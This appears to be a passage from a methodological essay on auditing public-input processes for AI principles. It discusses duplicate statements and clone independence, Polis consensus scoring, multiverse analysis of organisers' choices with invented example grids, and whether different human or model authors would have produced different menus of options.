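People who want a voting rule to ignore duplicates assume that the number of versions of an option depends only on how someone happened to write the menu. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think the number can be informative. They imagine a language model that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, so a clone-independent rule treats them as one option and elects the insult if a slight majority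 prefers it. Chooi and colleagues would instead let a group block any option if the group prefers a large enough share of the menu to it, a condition based on the proportional veto core. The minority could then block the insult. Chooi and colleagues take the insult's rarity as a sign that it is a fringe view.

A defender of clone independence can reply that majority rule causes the harm. If the menu had one neutral statement and one insulting one, the same majority would choose the insult, and clone independence only keeps that result the same when 98 more neutral statements are added. The protection those extra statements would give also depends on who writes the menu. If a biased generator wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, a small group that liked the insults could block the neutral statement.

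Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other things, drawing the characteristics of a random voter and having a model write from that person's perspective. Repetition would then be evidence of how common a view is, as long as the model imitates people accurately and the repetition doesn't come from the model's habits or an organiser's choices.

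They also call clone independence brittle because it applies only when every voter treats the options alike. Delemazure's proof supports them, but his data suggest the rules are still worth having. The stronger objection is about minorities and applies to any majority rule.

In the 2023 experiment, repetition was not a clear sign of an idea's importance, because the 30-vote requirement discouraged repeats and the moderators deleted duplicates. Without these limits, several people submitting the same idea independently would be some evidence that it was important.

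### A duplicate-injection test

An auditor can measure the effect of repetition by adding it deliberately. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Ask the organisers to state, before any votes come in, whether repeated ideas should count for more and why.
2. Choose a clear winner, a clear loser, a statement near the cut-off and a divisive statement. Have at least two people write paraphrases of each.
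3. Assign new participants at random to the original menu, the menu with paraphrases, or the original menu with the same number of unrelated statements. The last group shows how much of any change comes from a longer menu. Run the original menu twice to find the noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces.
4. Show some participants both versions of a statement and count how many vote differently on them. If many do, the versions are not near-duplicates.
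5. Have two people merge near-duplicates independently, following the same written instructions. Recompute the result under each person's coding and with no merging.
6. Record which ideas enter or leave the result, which wording survives, and whether votes or opinion groups change.

A good paraphrase gives participants no new information. If adding one moves an unrelated statement into or out of the result by more than the noise floor, and the unrelated additions do not, the change is a defect. Organisers who want repetition to count can defend such a change only when participants, not the auditor, submit the repeats.

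Polis is vulnerable to duplicates in two ways. First, participants see only some of the statements, so a paraphrase can take votes from the original. Suppose all eight voters in each of two groups agree with a statement. Its GAC is 9/10 × 9/10 = 0.81, above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723. If a paraphrase takes half the votes, each version gets four votes in each group, all in agreement, and scores 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.69. Both versions then miss the cut-off, even though nobody disagrees with either. The effect is small when statements have many votes. Statements in 2023 averaged at most about 139 votes, so the risk was greatest for late submissions, which had less time to collect votes.

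A paraphrase also adds a column to the vote table that nearly repeats an existing one. The software then gives disagreement on that statement about twice the weight when it maps the participants, which can change the opinion groups. An auditor can check this without recruiting anyone by duplicating a column in the published data and rerunning the analysis.

### Merging in the 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to keep repetition from adding weight. Anthropic did not do this with its own constitution, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. Repetition adds weight because Constitutional AI repeatedly draws principles from the list during training. If each of the 75 public principles is equally likely to come up, each makes up about 1.3 per cent of the draws. Splitting one back into two statements would raise that idea's share to 2/76, or about 2.6 per cent.

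One merger combined a statement asking for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with another asking for help "in an honest manner". A second coder might reasonably separate thoughtfulness from honesty. Such differences also affect which statements are included. If another coder counted ten more ideas in the same statements, the team would reach its target of 95 sooner and leave out roughly the last ten ideas. The final list does not show where the team's coders first disagreed. Two new coders could each repeat the count and the mergers from the published data, and an auditor could list the ideas that appear under only one coding.

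The existing votes provide little evidence on whether participants saw the merged statements as equivalent. Participants voted on about 38 of the 275 statements each. If those statements had been drawn at random, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair. An auditor would need a follow-up survey that shows the same people both original statements and the merged wording, which nobody voted on in 2023. If many respondents accept one original and reject the other, the auditor should undo the merger and recompute the list.

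## Recomputing the result under every defensible combination of choices

Undoing one merger and recomputing the list tests only one of the organisers' choices, and the effect of that choice can depend on the others. A merger might change nothing under the original cut-off but remove three rules under a stricter one. Psychologists had the same problem in their statistical analyses, and about ten years ago some of them began computing their results under every reasonable combination of choices.

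### How the method works

A researcher testing a hypothesis must decide which cases to exclude, how to measure each variable and which statistical model to use. Often several options are reasonable, and a reader who sees one analysis cannot tell whether another would have given a different result. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking the analysis whose result they prefer, but the plan still contains only one of the reasonable analyses.

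In a multiverse analysis, which dates from 2016, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each decision point, forms every combination, drops those that make no sense, and runs the analysis with each of the rest. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) describes the usual display as a plot of the p-values from all the versions. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

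Specification-curve analysis is a closely related method that adds a test of all the versions together. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) say that a version should be included only if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid, and does not repeat another version. For example, a researcher might add 1 or 1.1 to a variable before taking its logarithm, but should include only one of these versions because they are practically the same. The researcher then plots the estimated effects from lowest to highest, with marks under each estimate to show which choices produced it. The plot shows how widely the estimates range and which choices go with high or low ones.

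Simonsohn and colleagues applied this method to a 2014 claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. They found five main decisions in the analysis, including which storms to count and how to measure the femininity of a name. Jung and colleagues had excluded the two deadliest hurricanes, Katrina and Audrey. Other researchers might exclude only Katrina, exclude neither, or also exclude storms that did exceptional damage. Simonsohn and colleagues counted 1,728 reasonable combinations of choices.

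The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. The effect was in the predicted direction in 1,704 versions, or 98.6 per cent, but it was statistically significant in only 37 and not significant in almost 1,700. Critics and defenders of the claim could therefore each have chosen an analysis that supported their view.

It is hard to judge from these counts alone whether there is a real effect, because the versions use much the same data and tend to agree. The joint test therefore compares them with counts from shuffled data. Simonsohn and colleagues randomly reassigned the names to the hurricanes, which removed any link between names and deaths, and recomputed all 1,728 versions. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 versions were significant, so the 37 in the real data were not unusual (p = 0.85). Nor was the 98.6 per cent agreement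 on direction (p = 0.156).

In a second example, Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers invented résumés and found that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. This held in all 90 versions and was significant in 85. Shuffled data almost never produced as many significant results (p < 0.002). Their other finding, that these applicants gained less from a better résumé, was significant in only 13 versions, and two of the three joint tests did not support it.

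The joint test can also correct for a badly chosen model. In a simulation, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020, *Specification curve analysis*) applied a standard model for counts to data that broke its assumptions. The model gave false positives more than 40 per cent of the time. A joint test based on repeated resampling of the data gave them about 5 per cent of the time, the intended rate.

### A grid of 144 versions

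An auditor can follow the same steps for a public input process, recomputing the list of principles instead of the estimated effect. The grid below is invented, but an auditor could compute a real one from votes like those Anthropic and CIP collected in 2023.

| Decision point | Options | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Keep all accepted statements; drop vague ones; drop vague ones and those that combine several ideas | 3 |
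| Seed statements | Let them compete for places; leave them out of the ranking | 2 |
| Opinion groups | Two, three, four or five | 4 |
| Cut-off | The top 80, 95 or 110 distinct ideas | 3 |
| Merging | Follow the first coder's view of which statements share an idea; follow the second coder's | 2 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 versions. For each, the auditor removes the statements that the moderation rule excludes, groups the participants, calculates the group-aware consensus scores and goes down the ranking until the list has enough ideas. Some smaller choices also need settling, such as whether votes on the seeds still help to form the opinion groups when the seeds themselves cannot win. Here we assume they do, so the second option changes only which statements compete.

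The inclusion frequency of a principle is the share of the 144 versions in which it appears. The auditor should match principles by idea, because a seed and a participant's statement may express the same rule in different words. Suppose that four rules give these results:

| Rule | Versions that include it | Inclusion frequency | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect private information | 144 | 100% | Never |
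| Cite sources | 120 | 83% | Four or five groups and a cut-off of 80 |
| Be patient with users | 72 | 50% | Seeds excluded |
| Stay neutral on religion | 72 | 50% | Four or five groups |

The privacy rule survives every choice in the grid, though choices outside the grid could still affect it. The patience and religion rules appear equally often, but for different reasons. The patience rule came from the organisers, and no participant wrote anything like it, so its place depends on whether the organisers' own suggestions should count. The religion rule's place depends on how finely the software divides the participants. If it drops out because a real minority opposes it, the group scores are working as intended. An auditor should therefore report how often each rule appears under each option, as well as overall. The religion rule, for example, appears in all versions with two or three groups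 and in none with four or five.

Excluding the seeds also helps other statements, because the next idea in the ranking replaces each winning seed. Some participants' statements could have an inclusion frequency of about 50 per cent only because they never beat the seeds.

All 144 versions use the same votes, so agreement among them is not 144 separate pieces of evidence that the public supports a rule. The shuffling test does not apply directly, because participants were not randomly assigned to anything and there is no single effect to test. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping for studies without random assignment, and an auditor could adapt it. The auditor would draw 1,002 participants at random from the original 1,002, allowing repeats, and recompute the whole grid. Doing this 500 times would take 72,000 recomputations and show how much each inclusion frequency depends on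 who happened to take part. If the frequency for the sources rule ranged from 60 to 100 per cent across these samples, its original 83 per cent would not show that it is more fragile than the privacy rule.

### Finding the choice that matters most

A smaller audit starts from the published version and changes one choice at a time. For this grid it needs only ten versions: the original, two with other moderation rules, one with another treatment of seeds, three with other numbers of groups, two with other cut-offs and one with another way of merging.

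If the original used two groups and a cut-off of 95, the sources rule would appear in all ten versions, and the auditor would conclude that none of the choices affects it. But it is missing from 24 versions in the full grid. It ranks in the top 80 ideas with two or three groups, and between 81st and 95th with four or five.

| Number of groups | Top 80 ideas | Top 95 ideas | Top 110 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
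| Two | Included | Included | Included |
| Three | Included | Included | Included |
| Four | Missing | Included | Included |
| Five | Missing | Included | Included |

Each cell covers 12 versions, one for every combination of the other three choices. The rule drops out only if the auditor both forms more groups and shortens the list, so neither change alone reveals the problem. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one choice depends on another.

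The starting point also affects what a one-at-a-time audit shows. If the organisers had started with five groups and a cut-off of 80, the sources rule would have been missing, and changing either choice could have restored it. The same audit would then have shown that both choices were decisive.

To measure how much each choice contributes, an auditor can divide up the variance, a standard measure of how much a result varies. Count a version as 1 if it includes the rule and 0 if it does not. If the inclusion frequency is p, the variance is p × (1 − p). The share due to one decision point alone is then:

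share = variance of the average inclusion across the options at that point ÷ p(1 − p)

For the sources rule, p is 5/6 and the variance is 5/36. The average inclusion is 1/2 with a cut-off of 80 and 1 with each of the other two cut-offs. These three averages have a variance of 2/36, so the cut-off alone accounts for 40 per cent of the variation. The averages for two, three, four and five groups are 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3, with a variance of 1/36, so the number of groups accounts for 20 per cent. The other three decision points contribute nothing. The remaining 40 per cent comes from the interaction between the cut-off and the number of groups.

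To find the most important choice for a whole list, the auditor adds up the variances of all the rules. For the four rules in the example:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | 43% |
| Treatment of seeds | 39% |
| Cut-off | 9% |
| Groups and cut-off together | 9% |
| Moderation and merging | 0% |

The auditor should therefore look first for evidence about how many groups there really are. These simple shares add up to 100 per cent because the grid contains every combination. If the auditor drops some, the options are no longer balanced and the contributions can overlap.

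*Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) proposed that software for multiverse analysis should identify the decisions with the greatest impact. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) offers a framework, DECIDE, for measuring the importance of decisions in data analysis.

A larger grid may need sampling. Other choices in Polis include the minimum number of votes per participant, the method for filling empty cells and the number of dimensions for its map. Three options for each would multiply the 144 versions by 27, to 3,888, and bootstrapping would multiply the work again. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest computing a random subset of a few thousand versions when the full set is too large. Even with 1,000 random versions, an inclusion frequency would usually be within about three percentage points of its value in the full grid. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*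 (2023) describes an interface that updates such estimates and their margins of error as the computer works through the sample, so the researcher can decide when to stop.

### What stored votes can and cannot answer

Simonsohn and colleagues did not vary the list of storms in their hurricane grid. They thought it would be sensible to do so, because Jung and colleagues had used only Atlantic hurricanes, and tropical storms and hurricanes elsewhere also have names and cause deaths. But they kept the list fixed because in most studies researchers cannot expand their data so easily.

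An auditor of a public input process faces a similar limit when testing the choices that shape the menu of options. Stored votes are enough to test different groupings and cut-offs, because these are applied after people have voted. They can only partly show how the other choices affected the result.

| Decision point | What an auditor can recompute | What needs new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | A stricter rule that removes more statements | A looser rule that restores rejected statements, or their original wording |
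| Seed statements | The list without the seeds | How people would have voted, and what they would have written, after seeing different seeds |
| Merging | A different division of the original statements into ideas | Whether people accept the merged wording |
| Participants | The result for part of the sample | The result for people whom the organisers did not recruit |
| Platform | Another way of scoring the same agree-or-disagree votes | Direct comparisons between pairs of statements |

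The grid of 144 combinations therefore tests moderation in only one direction. Its test of the seeds is also weaker than it looks, because removing a seed from the ranking does not remove its influence on the people who read it before voting or writing. Even if every statement written by participants kept its place without the seeds, this would not confirm Huang and colleagues' view that the seeds made no material difference.

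A stronger audit would hold a separate vote for each combination of moderation rule and seeds, or six votes for three rules and two sets of seeds. The auditor could then apply the four numbers of groups, three cut-offs and two ways of merging to each vote by computer, which again gives 6 × 24 = 144 versions. But the six groups of participants would also differ by chance, so the auditor should hold at least one of the votes twice to measure the noise floor. At 1,000 participants each, the seven votes would need 7,000 people. An auditor with less money could vary only the seeds, but would then miss any interaction with moderation.

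The organisers of the two large processes described earlier report neither kind of grid in their own accounts. OpenAI's comparison of two automated methods varied only one decision point. Multiverse analysis is spreading, however. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies it to three case studies in computational social science, and *Multicurious* is a guide for researchers in any discipline.

### When the choices are not equally good

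The main objection to the method is that counting versions makes sense only if they are about equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that bad versions can quickly outnumber good ones. Suppose a grid has five decision points with two options each, and one option is clearly better at each point. Only one of the 32 combinations, or about 3 per cent, then uses the better option throughout. With three options at each point, the figure is 0.4 per cent. The average over such a grid mostly reflects combinations that include at least one worse option.

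They demonstrated this with invented data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect on depression of 0.20 on a standardised scale. They then ran 1,216 versions of the analysis, combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four ways of handling extreme values. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27 per cent of the estimates were significant, so a researcher could easily have concluded that there was no effect.

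Many of these versions were poor. Some measured inflammation with a single unreliable marker. Others controlled for fatigue, which distorted the estimate because fatigue in the invented data was a consequence of both inflammation and depression. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the choices they could justify, six versions remained. All six gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. The estimates were below 0.20 because even the better measures of inflammation were imperfect.

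Del Giudice and Gangestad also considered a second theory, in which inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression. Under that theory it was right to control for fatigue, and the six justified versions of the analysis gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01. The data fitted both theories equally well. Keeping only the justified versions did not settle whether there was an effect, but it reduced 1,216 results to one disagreement about fatigue.

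One recommendation is to sort decision points into three types. If the options are equivalent in practice, they belong in one grid. If some are better, the researcher should drop the worse ones. If nobody knows which are better, the researcher should explore them separately and not average over them. Options that answer different questions also belong in separate grids.

This advice considerably changes the results for the 144 versions. The two coders' decisions are probably equivalent if both followed the same instructions. The three cut-offs may be too, since Huang and colleagues saw "no particular 'true' reference point" for theirs. But the two treatments of seeds are not equivalent, because one tests which rules the public supports and the other tests which of its own proposals it supports. The auditor should therefore split the grid by seed treatment into two sets of 72 versions. The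 patience rule then has a frequency of 100 per cent in one set and zero in the other.

The number of groups is harder to classify. If four or five groups were much less clearly separated than the two that Polis chose in 2023, the auditor could drop those versions, and all four rules in the example would appear in every remaining version that lets seeds compete. But Gelauff could not always reproduce the number of groups that Polis had reported, which is a reason to treat the choice as uncertain. The auditor should then report the results for each number of groups separately. Readers would learn more about the religion rule from these results than from its overall frequency of 50 per cent.

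A careless grid can also make a result look fragile when it is not. Suppose the auditor uses the 2023 score of 0.723 as the cut-off instead of a number of ideas, and a statement has an estimated 88 per cent agreement in every group, however many groups there are. With two groups, its GAC is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, which passes. With three groups it is 0.68, with four 0.60 and with five 0.53. The statement passes in only one of the four versions, despite constant support, because each additional group multiplies the score by another 0.88. An auditor who wants a fixed cut-off should adjust it for the number of groups.

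Small groups cause a related problem. A statement with 139 votes might get only seven from a group that contains a twentieth of the participants. If all seven agree, the estimate for that group is still only 8/9, or 0.89, which lowers the GAC by 11 per cent although nobody in the group objects. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise published analyses for similar reasons. Orben and Przybylski's study of adolescents' well-being and technology use included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being in one grid. One of the full questionnaires has a reliability of about 0.80, but Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question from it has a reliability of only about 0.14.

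Redundant options can make a fragile result look robust, just as clones can distort a vote. The sources rule fails when a cut-off of 80 is combined with four or five groups. If the auditor replaces the three cut-offs with 80, 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99, the rule's inclusion frequency rises from 83 to 92 per cent, because 80 is now one of six cut-offs instead of one of three.

### Deciding what belongs in the grid

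These examples show that whoever selects the options can influence the audit, just as whoever selects the statements can influence the vote. A developer that wants its list to look stable could call the options that threaten it unreasonable and drop them. A critic could add poor options until hardly any rule survived. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must publish their reason for accepting or rejecting each option, so that others can check it. This helps, but people can find reasons for almost any choice once they know its effect.

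Fixing the grid in advance is a better protection. Simonsohn and colleagues note that researchers can register a whole set of analyses before they see the data, instead of just one. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* observes that in practice analysts may look at the results, change their minds about what is reasonable and run the grid again. Some of these changes are improvements, such as correcting the cut-off that became stricter with every additional group. An auditor who makes such a change should publish the results of both grids and explain it.

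Including more combinations does not make the analysis more reliable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* advises leaving out nonsensical and redundant ones to keep the analysis meaningful and to save time and energy. It cites a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) with 3.6 billion combinations, which Auspurg (2025) criticised for exaggerating uncertainty because most of them were inferior.

Options can also be weighted instead of simply kept or dropped. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) lists weighting among recent developments of the method. For example, the auditor could give the two-group option a weight of 40 per cent, three groups 30, four groups 20 and five groups 10. The religion rule's inclusion frequency would then rise from 50 to 70 per cent, and the sources rule's from 83 to 90. The weights need as much justification as the options did, and a single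 weighted figure makes it harder to see what a rule depends on, so it is more useful alongside the separate results than in place of them.

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will disagree about which analyses are reasonable, and they do not think an algorithm could decide for them. They value the method because it separates two kinds of disagreement. If two researchers accept the same set of analyses but reported different ones, computing the whole set resolves the dispute. If they accept different sets, they need to argue about theory.

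Organisers of a new process can register their grid before the first vote. It is too late to do this for the 2023 experiment, because the votes have been public for years and an auditor cannot prove that they did not try several grids first. A partial remedy is to ask several people with different views of the process, including someone from the developer and one of its critics, to write grids independently, using only the description of the process. The auditor would then compute each grid and publish the inclusion frequencies side by side. If a rule did well only in the developer's grid, readers would know which options to argue about.

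## Having different people or models write the options

A grid of recomputed versions, however large, contains only the statements written for the original vote, so a rule that nobody proposed has an inclusion frequency of zero. To find out whether the same public would have chosen different rules if other people had written the options, an auditor has to commission new sets of options and put them to new voters.

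### The basic experiment

An option generator is whoever or whatever writes the options, such as the organisers, the participants or a language model. The auditor gives several generators the same brief, which states the question, the scope, and the number and length of the statements. Each generator writes a menu without seeing the other menus. The auditor then recruits one pool of participants and randomly assigns each person to one menu. The instructions, platform, votes per person, moderation rule and scoring method are the same for every menu. The people who merge similar statements should not know who wrote them.

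Random assignment makes the samples comparable, but they still differ by chance. Suppose 70 per cent of the public supports a statement and 139 people in each of two samples vote on it, about the average number of votes per statement in 2023. The gap between the two results then has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. Statements near the cut-off will often pass in one sample and fail in the other, even on the same menu. The auditor should therefore put each menu to at least two samples to measure how much results differ by chance alone.

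Here is an invented result for two menus of 60 statements, where the process keeps the 20 best-supported ideas:

| Comparison | Ideas in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Menu A, first sample and second sample | 17 |
| Menu B, first sample and second sample | 17 |
| Menu A and menu B (average) | 11 |

Chance alone replaces three ideas and a change of author replaces nine, so the change of author accounts for about six of the nine. The auditor can then look at the nine ideas that won on menu A but not on menu B. Suppose four of them were on menu B in different words but scored too low to win, which could be due to wording, competition from other statements or chance. The other five were never on menu B, so the auditor tests all 29 ideas that won on either menu with a fresh sample. If the five finish in the top 20 again, menu B's author left out rules that the public would have chosen. If they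 don't, they may have won on menu A only because its other options were weak.

If a developer's employee and an outside critic write different lists of options, the auditor knows that authorship matters but can't tell whether the difference comes from their jobs or simply from their being two different people. The auditor needs at least two authors of each kind to see whether the lists differ more between kinds than within them.

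When participants can add statements, early statements influence what later participants write, so a conversation among 1,000 people is only one observation of the effect of a set of seed statements. Six conversations of 300 people, three with each set of seeds, would be more informative than two conversations of 900.

The cost is manageable for a developer. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which members of the US public and experts develop a policy over several rounds. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 participants and cost around $10,000. The invented experiment above needs five votes, so it would cost about $50,000 even if each vote cost as much as a full run. An auditor with less money could estimate some of the votes instead of collecting them.

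Konya and colleagues ran their process three times, each on a different subject (medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts), so comparing the runs would not isolate the effect of who wrote the options. Between 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported the final guidelines, which is strong evidence that people found them acceptable, but guidelines from another author might have received as much support or more.

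### How organisers' seeds fare on Polis

There is much more evidence on how organisers' statements perform in ordinary use. Gelauff's preprint of August 2026 covers 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting began. These made up 17.6 per cent of the final statements in the median conversation and 77 per cent in the conversation with the highest share.

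Participants agreed less with the seeds than with each other's statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author, 70.1 per cent of the opening seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84.2 per cent of approved participant statements. Disagree votes made up 29.4 per cent of the votes on seeds and 17.0 per cent of those on participants' statements.

The comparison does not show that organisers are worse at writing popular rules. Nobody assigned statements to authors at random, and organisers may include divisive seeds on purpose. For the 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues tagged eight of their 21 seeds as potentially controversial. The participants' statements had also passed moderation, whereas organisers do not normally reject their own seeds.

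The software could also widen the gap, because Polis usually shows popular statements more often. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one with ten disagree votes. An unpopular participant statement may therefore never collect seven votes, and so drop out of the comparison. An unpopular seed is more likely to reach seven because it is present from the start, when Polis has few other statements to show.

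This explanation may be testable because a software error made Polis give all statements the same weight from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests that if the usual weighting caused the gap, the figures should differ for conversations from that period. However, establishing which conversations the error affected is difficult.

Even a causal estimate of this gap would show only whether organisers write less popular statements. An auditor also needs to know whether the organisers' statements changed what participants went on to propose.

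### Did the seeds matter in 2023?

Huang and colleagues doubted that their seed statements had mattered, because participants wrote most of the statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

The numbers partly support the first reason. Seeds made up 7.6 per cent of the statements, less than half the share in Gelauff's median conversation. Of the nine seeds that appear in the final principles, the team merged five with similar statements from participants. The other four became principles on their own, making up about 5 per cent of the 75 principles. Under these four, the model should not be threatening or aggressive, should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty, should respect human rights, and should not give information without high confidence in it. Participants also did not endorse everything the organisers proposed. None of the eight seeds tagged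 as controversial reached the final list in its original form, although a differently worded rule about conspiracy theories did.

These counts don't measure how the seeds affected what people wrote. Someone who wanted a ban on endorsing torture had no reason to propose one that was already listed, and the moderators deleted duplicates. Participants might therefore have supplied all four principles if the organisers had not. The seeds could also have drawn attention to some subjects and away from others, which would have influenced even the principles that participants wrote themselves.

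The team's second reason is weak on this point. Participants voted on 30 statements before writing their own. If those 30 had been drawn at random from all 275, about 92 per cent of participants would have seen at least one seed before writing. Polis does not draw at random, so this is only a rough guide, but the first few voters were probably not the only ones who saw seeds.

The claim is plausible for most of the list, but only a new experiment can confirm it. An auditor could run several conversations with the original seeds and several with seeds from another team. If participants proposed a rule against torture in a conversation without a seed about torture, the original seed was probably unnecessary for that rule. Leaving out the seeds would be a poorer test, because participants in the original team's pilots misunderstood the task without them. The auditor could add a third group of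 conversations that open with examples on an unrelated subject, such as rules for a public library, so that participants learn the format without being given any answers.

### What OpenAI's overlapping proposals show

In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, about 1,000 people ranked responses that models had written. The company chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. For each prompt, it generated three responses meant to cover different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

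People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A figure like this depends on which responses are compared. Suppose agreement means that a person and the ranker put two responses in the same order. Four responses make six pairs. If one response is so bad that everyone, including the ranker, puts it last, three of the six pairs match automatically. If the ranker orders the other three responses at random, half of the remaining pairs will match on average, so total agreement will average 75 per cent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's responses were this uneven in quality, but other responses to the same prompts could have given a figure well above or below 80 per cent.

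In OpenAI's automated search for amendments, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The batch and one-at-a-time versions of this method had "substantial overlap", which suggests that how much the model read at once did not matter much.

The overlap doesn't show whether the results would survive a different set of options, because both versions used the same prompts, responses, human rankings and ranker. If none of the prompts had raised the storage of users' personal data, for instance, neither version would have had evidence for a rule about it, and their proposals could still have overlapped completely. Repeating the analysis with another base model would test how much the results depend on the ranker's interpretation of the Model Spec, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges, but it would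 not change the set of options.

OpenAI also had a researcher read the feedback and draft changes, which a model checked against participants' written explanations. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. This is a single case, but it shows why agreement between two similar methods is limited reassurance, since both can overlook the same thing.

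To test whether the results depend on the options, a second team would write new prompts and responses about the same parts of the Model Spec, and OpenAI would randomly assign participants to one set or the other. If both sets led to much the same proposals, that would be far better evidence that the proposals reflect public opinion.

### What independence requires

Keeping generators apart is not enough to make them independent. If the brief gives honesty, safety and fairness as examples of suitable subjects, every generator will probably write about those three. Generators with the same training or employer may also overlook the same subjects, even if they have never spoken to each other.

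A method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many ideas two generators both missed. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry marks. Suppose two generators write 60 and 50 distinct ideas, with 30 in common. If the generators are independent and every idea is equally easy to think of, the estimated number of relevant ideas is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two menus together contain 80 distinct ideas, so about 20 are missing from both.

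If the generators tend to produce the same ideas, the same calculation gives too low an estimate. With 48 ideas in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 48, or about 62, which is the number of distinct ideas on the two menus combined. The auditor would conclude that nothing was missing, even if there were still 100 relevant ideas and both generators had missed the same 38.

### Language models often make the same choices

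An auditor can easily use a second language model as the independent generator, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gives a reason to be careful. Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one item in each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also simply to pick a word. Each model answered each prompt eight times.

Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees the models named, and hammer made up 95 per cent of the tools. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. The large developers' models were at least as uniform as the whole group, so choosing two well-known models from different companies does not avoid the problem.

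People's answers varied more than the models' did. In 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable data, the most common answer made up on average 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's first answers. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. For example, 14 per cent of people named orange as a fruit, but the models did so in only 3 of 828 answers. The comparison is approximate because the human data came from US undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many items as they could.

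One-word answers are very different from principles for a chatbot. A model that writes 60 statements has to go well beyond its first idea, so two menus should differ more than two one-word answers do. Virtues, the category closest to the subject, was also one of the least uniform. The most common answer, honesty, made up just 23 per cent. The study therefore doesn't show how much two models' menus would overlap, but it does show that an auditor should measure the overlap instead of assuming that different models will write different options.

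Researchers dispute some of the earlier evidence for convergence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity. They gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and converted the responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Responses from different models were, on average, between 71 and 82 per cent similar.

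Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of unrelated responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold for calling responses alike. The original responses passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence does not settle whether models are diverse. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

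Parikh's study avoids this objection because it counts identical words instead of comparing embeddings. It makes convergence more credible for simple choices but doesn't settle the dispute about longer texts. The objection matters for an auditor who compares two menus by embeddings, because statements about the same chatbot can score as similar even when they recommend different rules.

Swapping models is still worth doing, but a change in the result is more informative than no change. If options from even two similar models lead the public to principles that differ by more than the noise floor, the result is fragile. If the principles stay the same, it may be only because the models offered the same ideas. Drawing a second set of options from the same model is a weaker test than swapping models, since it measures only how much that model's output varies between attempts.

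### Human authors, opposed briefs and open submission

People could write the options instead of a model, and Parikh's comparison suggests that their ideas would be more varied. But a handful of colleagues may have much the same outlook, so the auditor should recruit writers with different occupations and political views. The auditor should also ask them not to use a chatbot, because otherwise they may submit options that a model wrote.

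Giving writers opposing briefs makes the options more varied. One author might write rules for a user who wants a chatbot to follow every instruction, and another for someone whom such a user could harm. This can work with models too, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse by their measures. But the brief has to name a viewpoint, because a request for unusual principles might produce the same few from every model. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers, compared with four for an ordinary fruit, though three of the 12 made up 84 per cent of the responses.

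The weakness of opposed briefs is that somebody must choose the viewpoints, which will probably cover the disagreements the auditor already knows about and miss the others.

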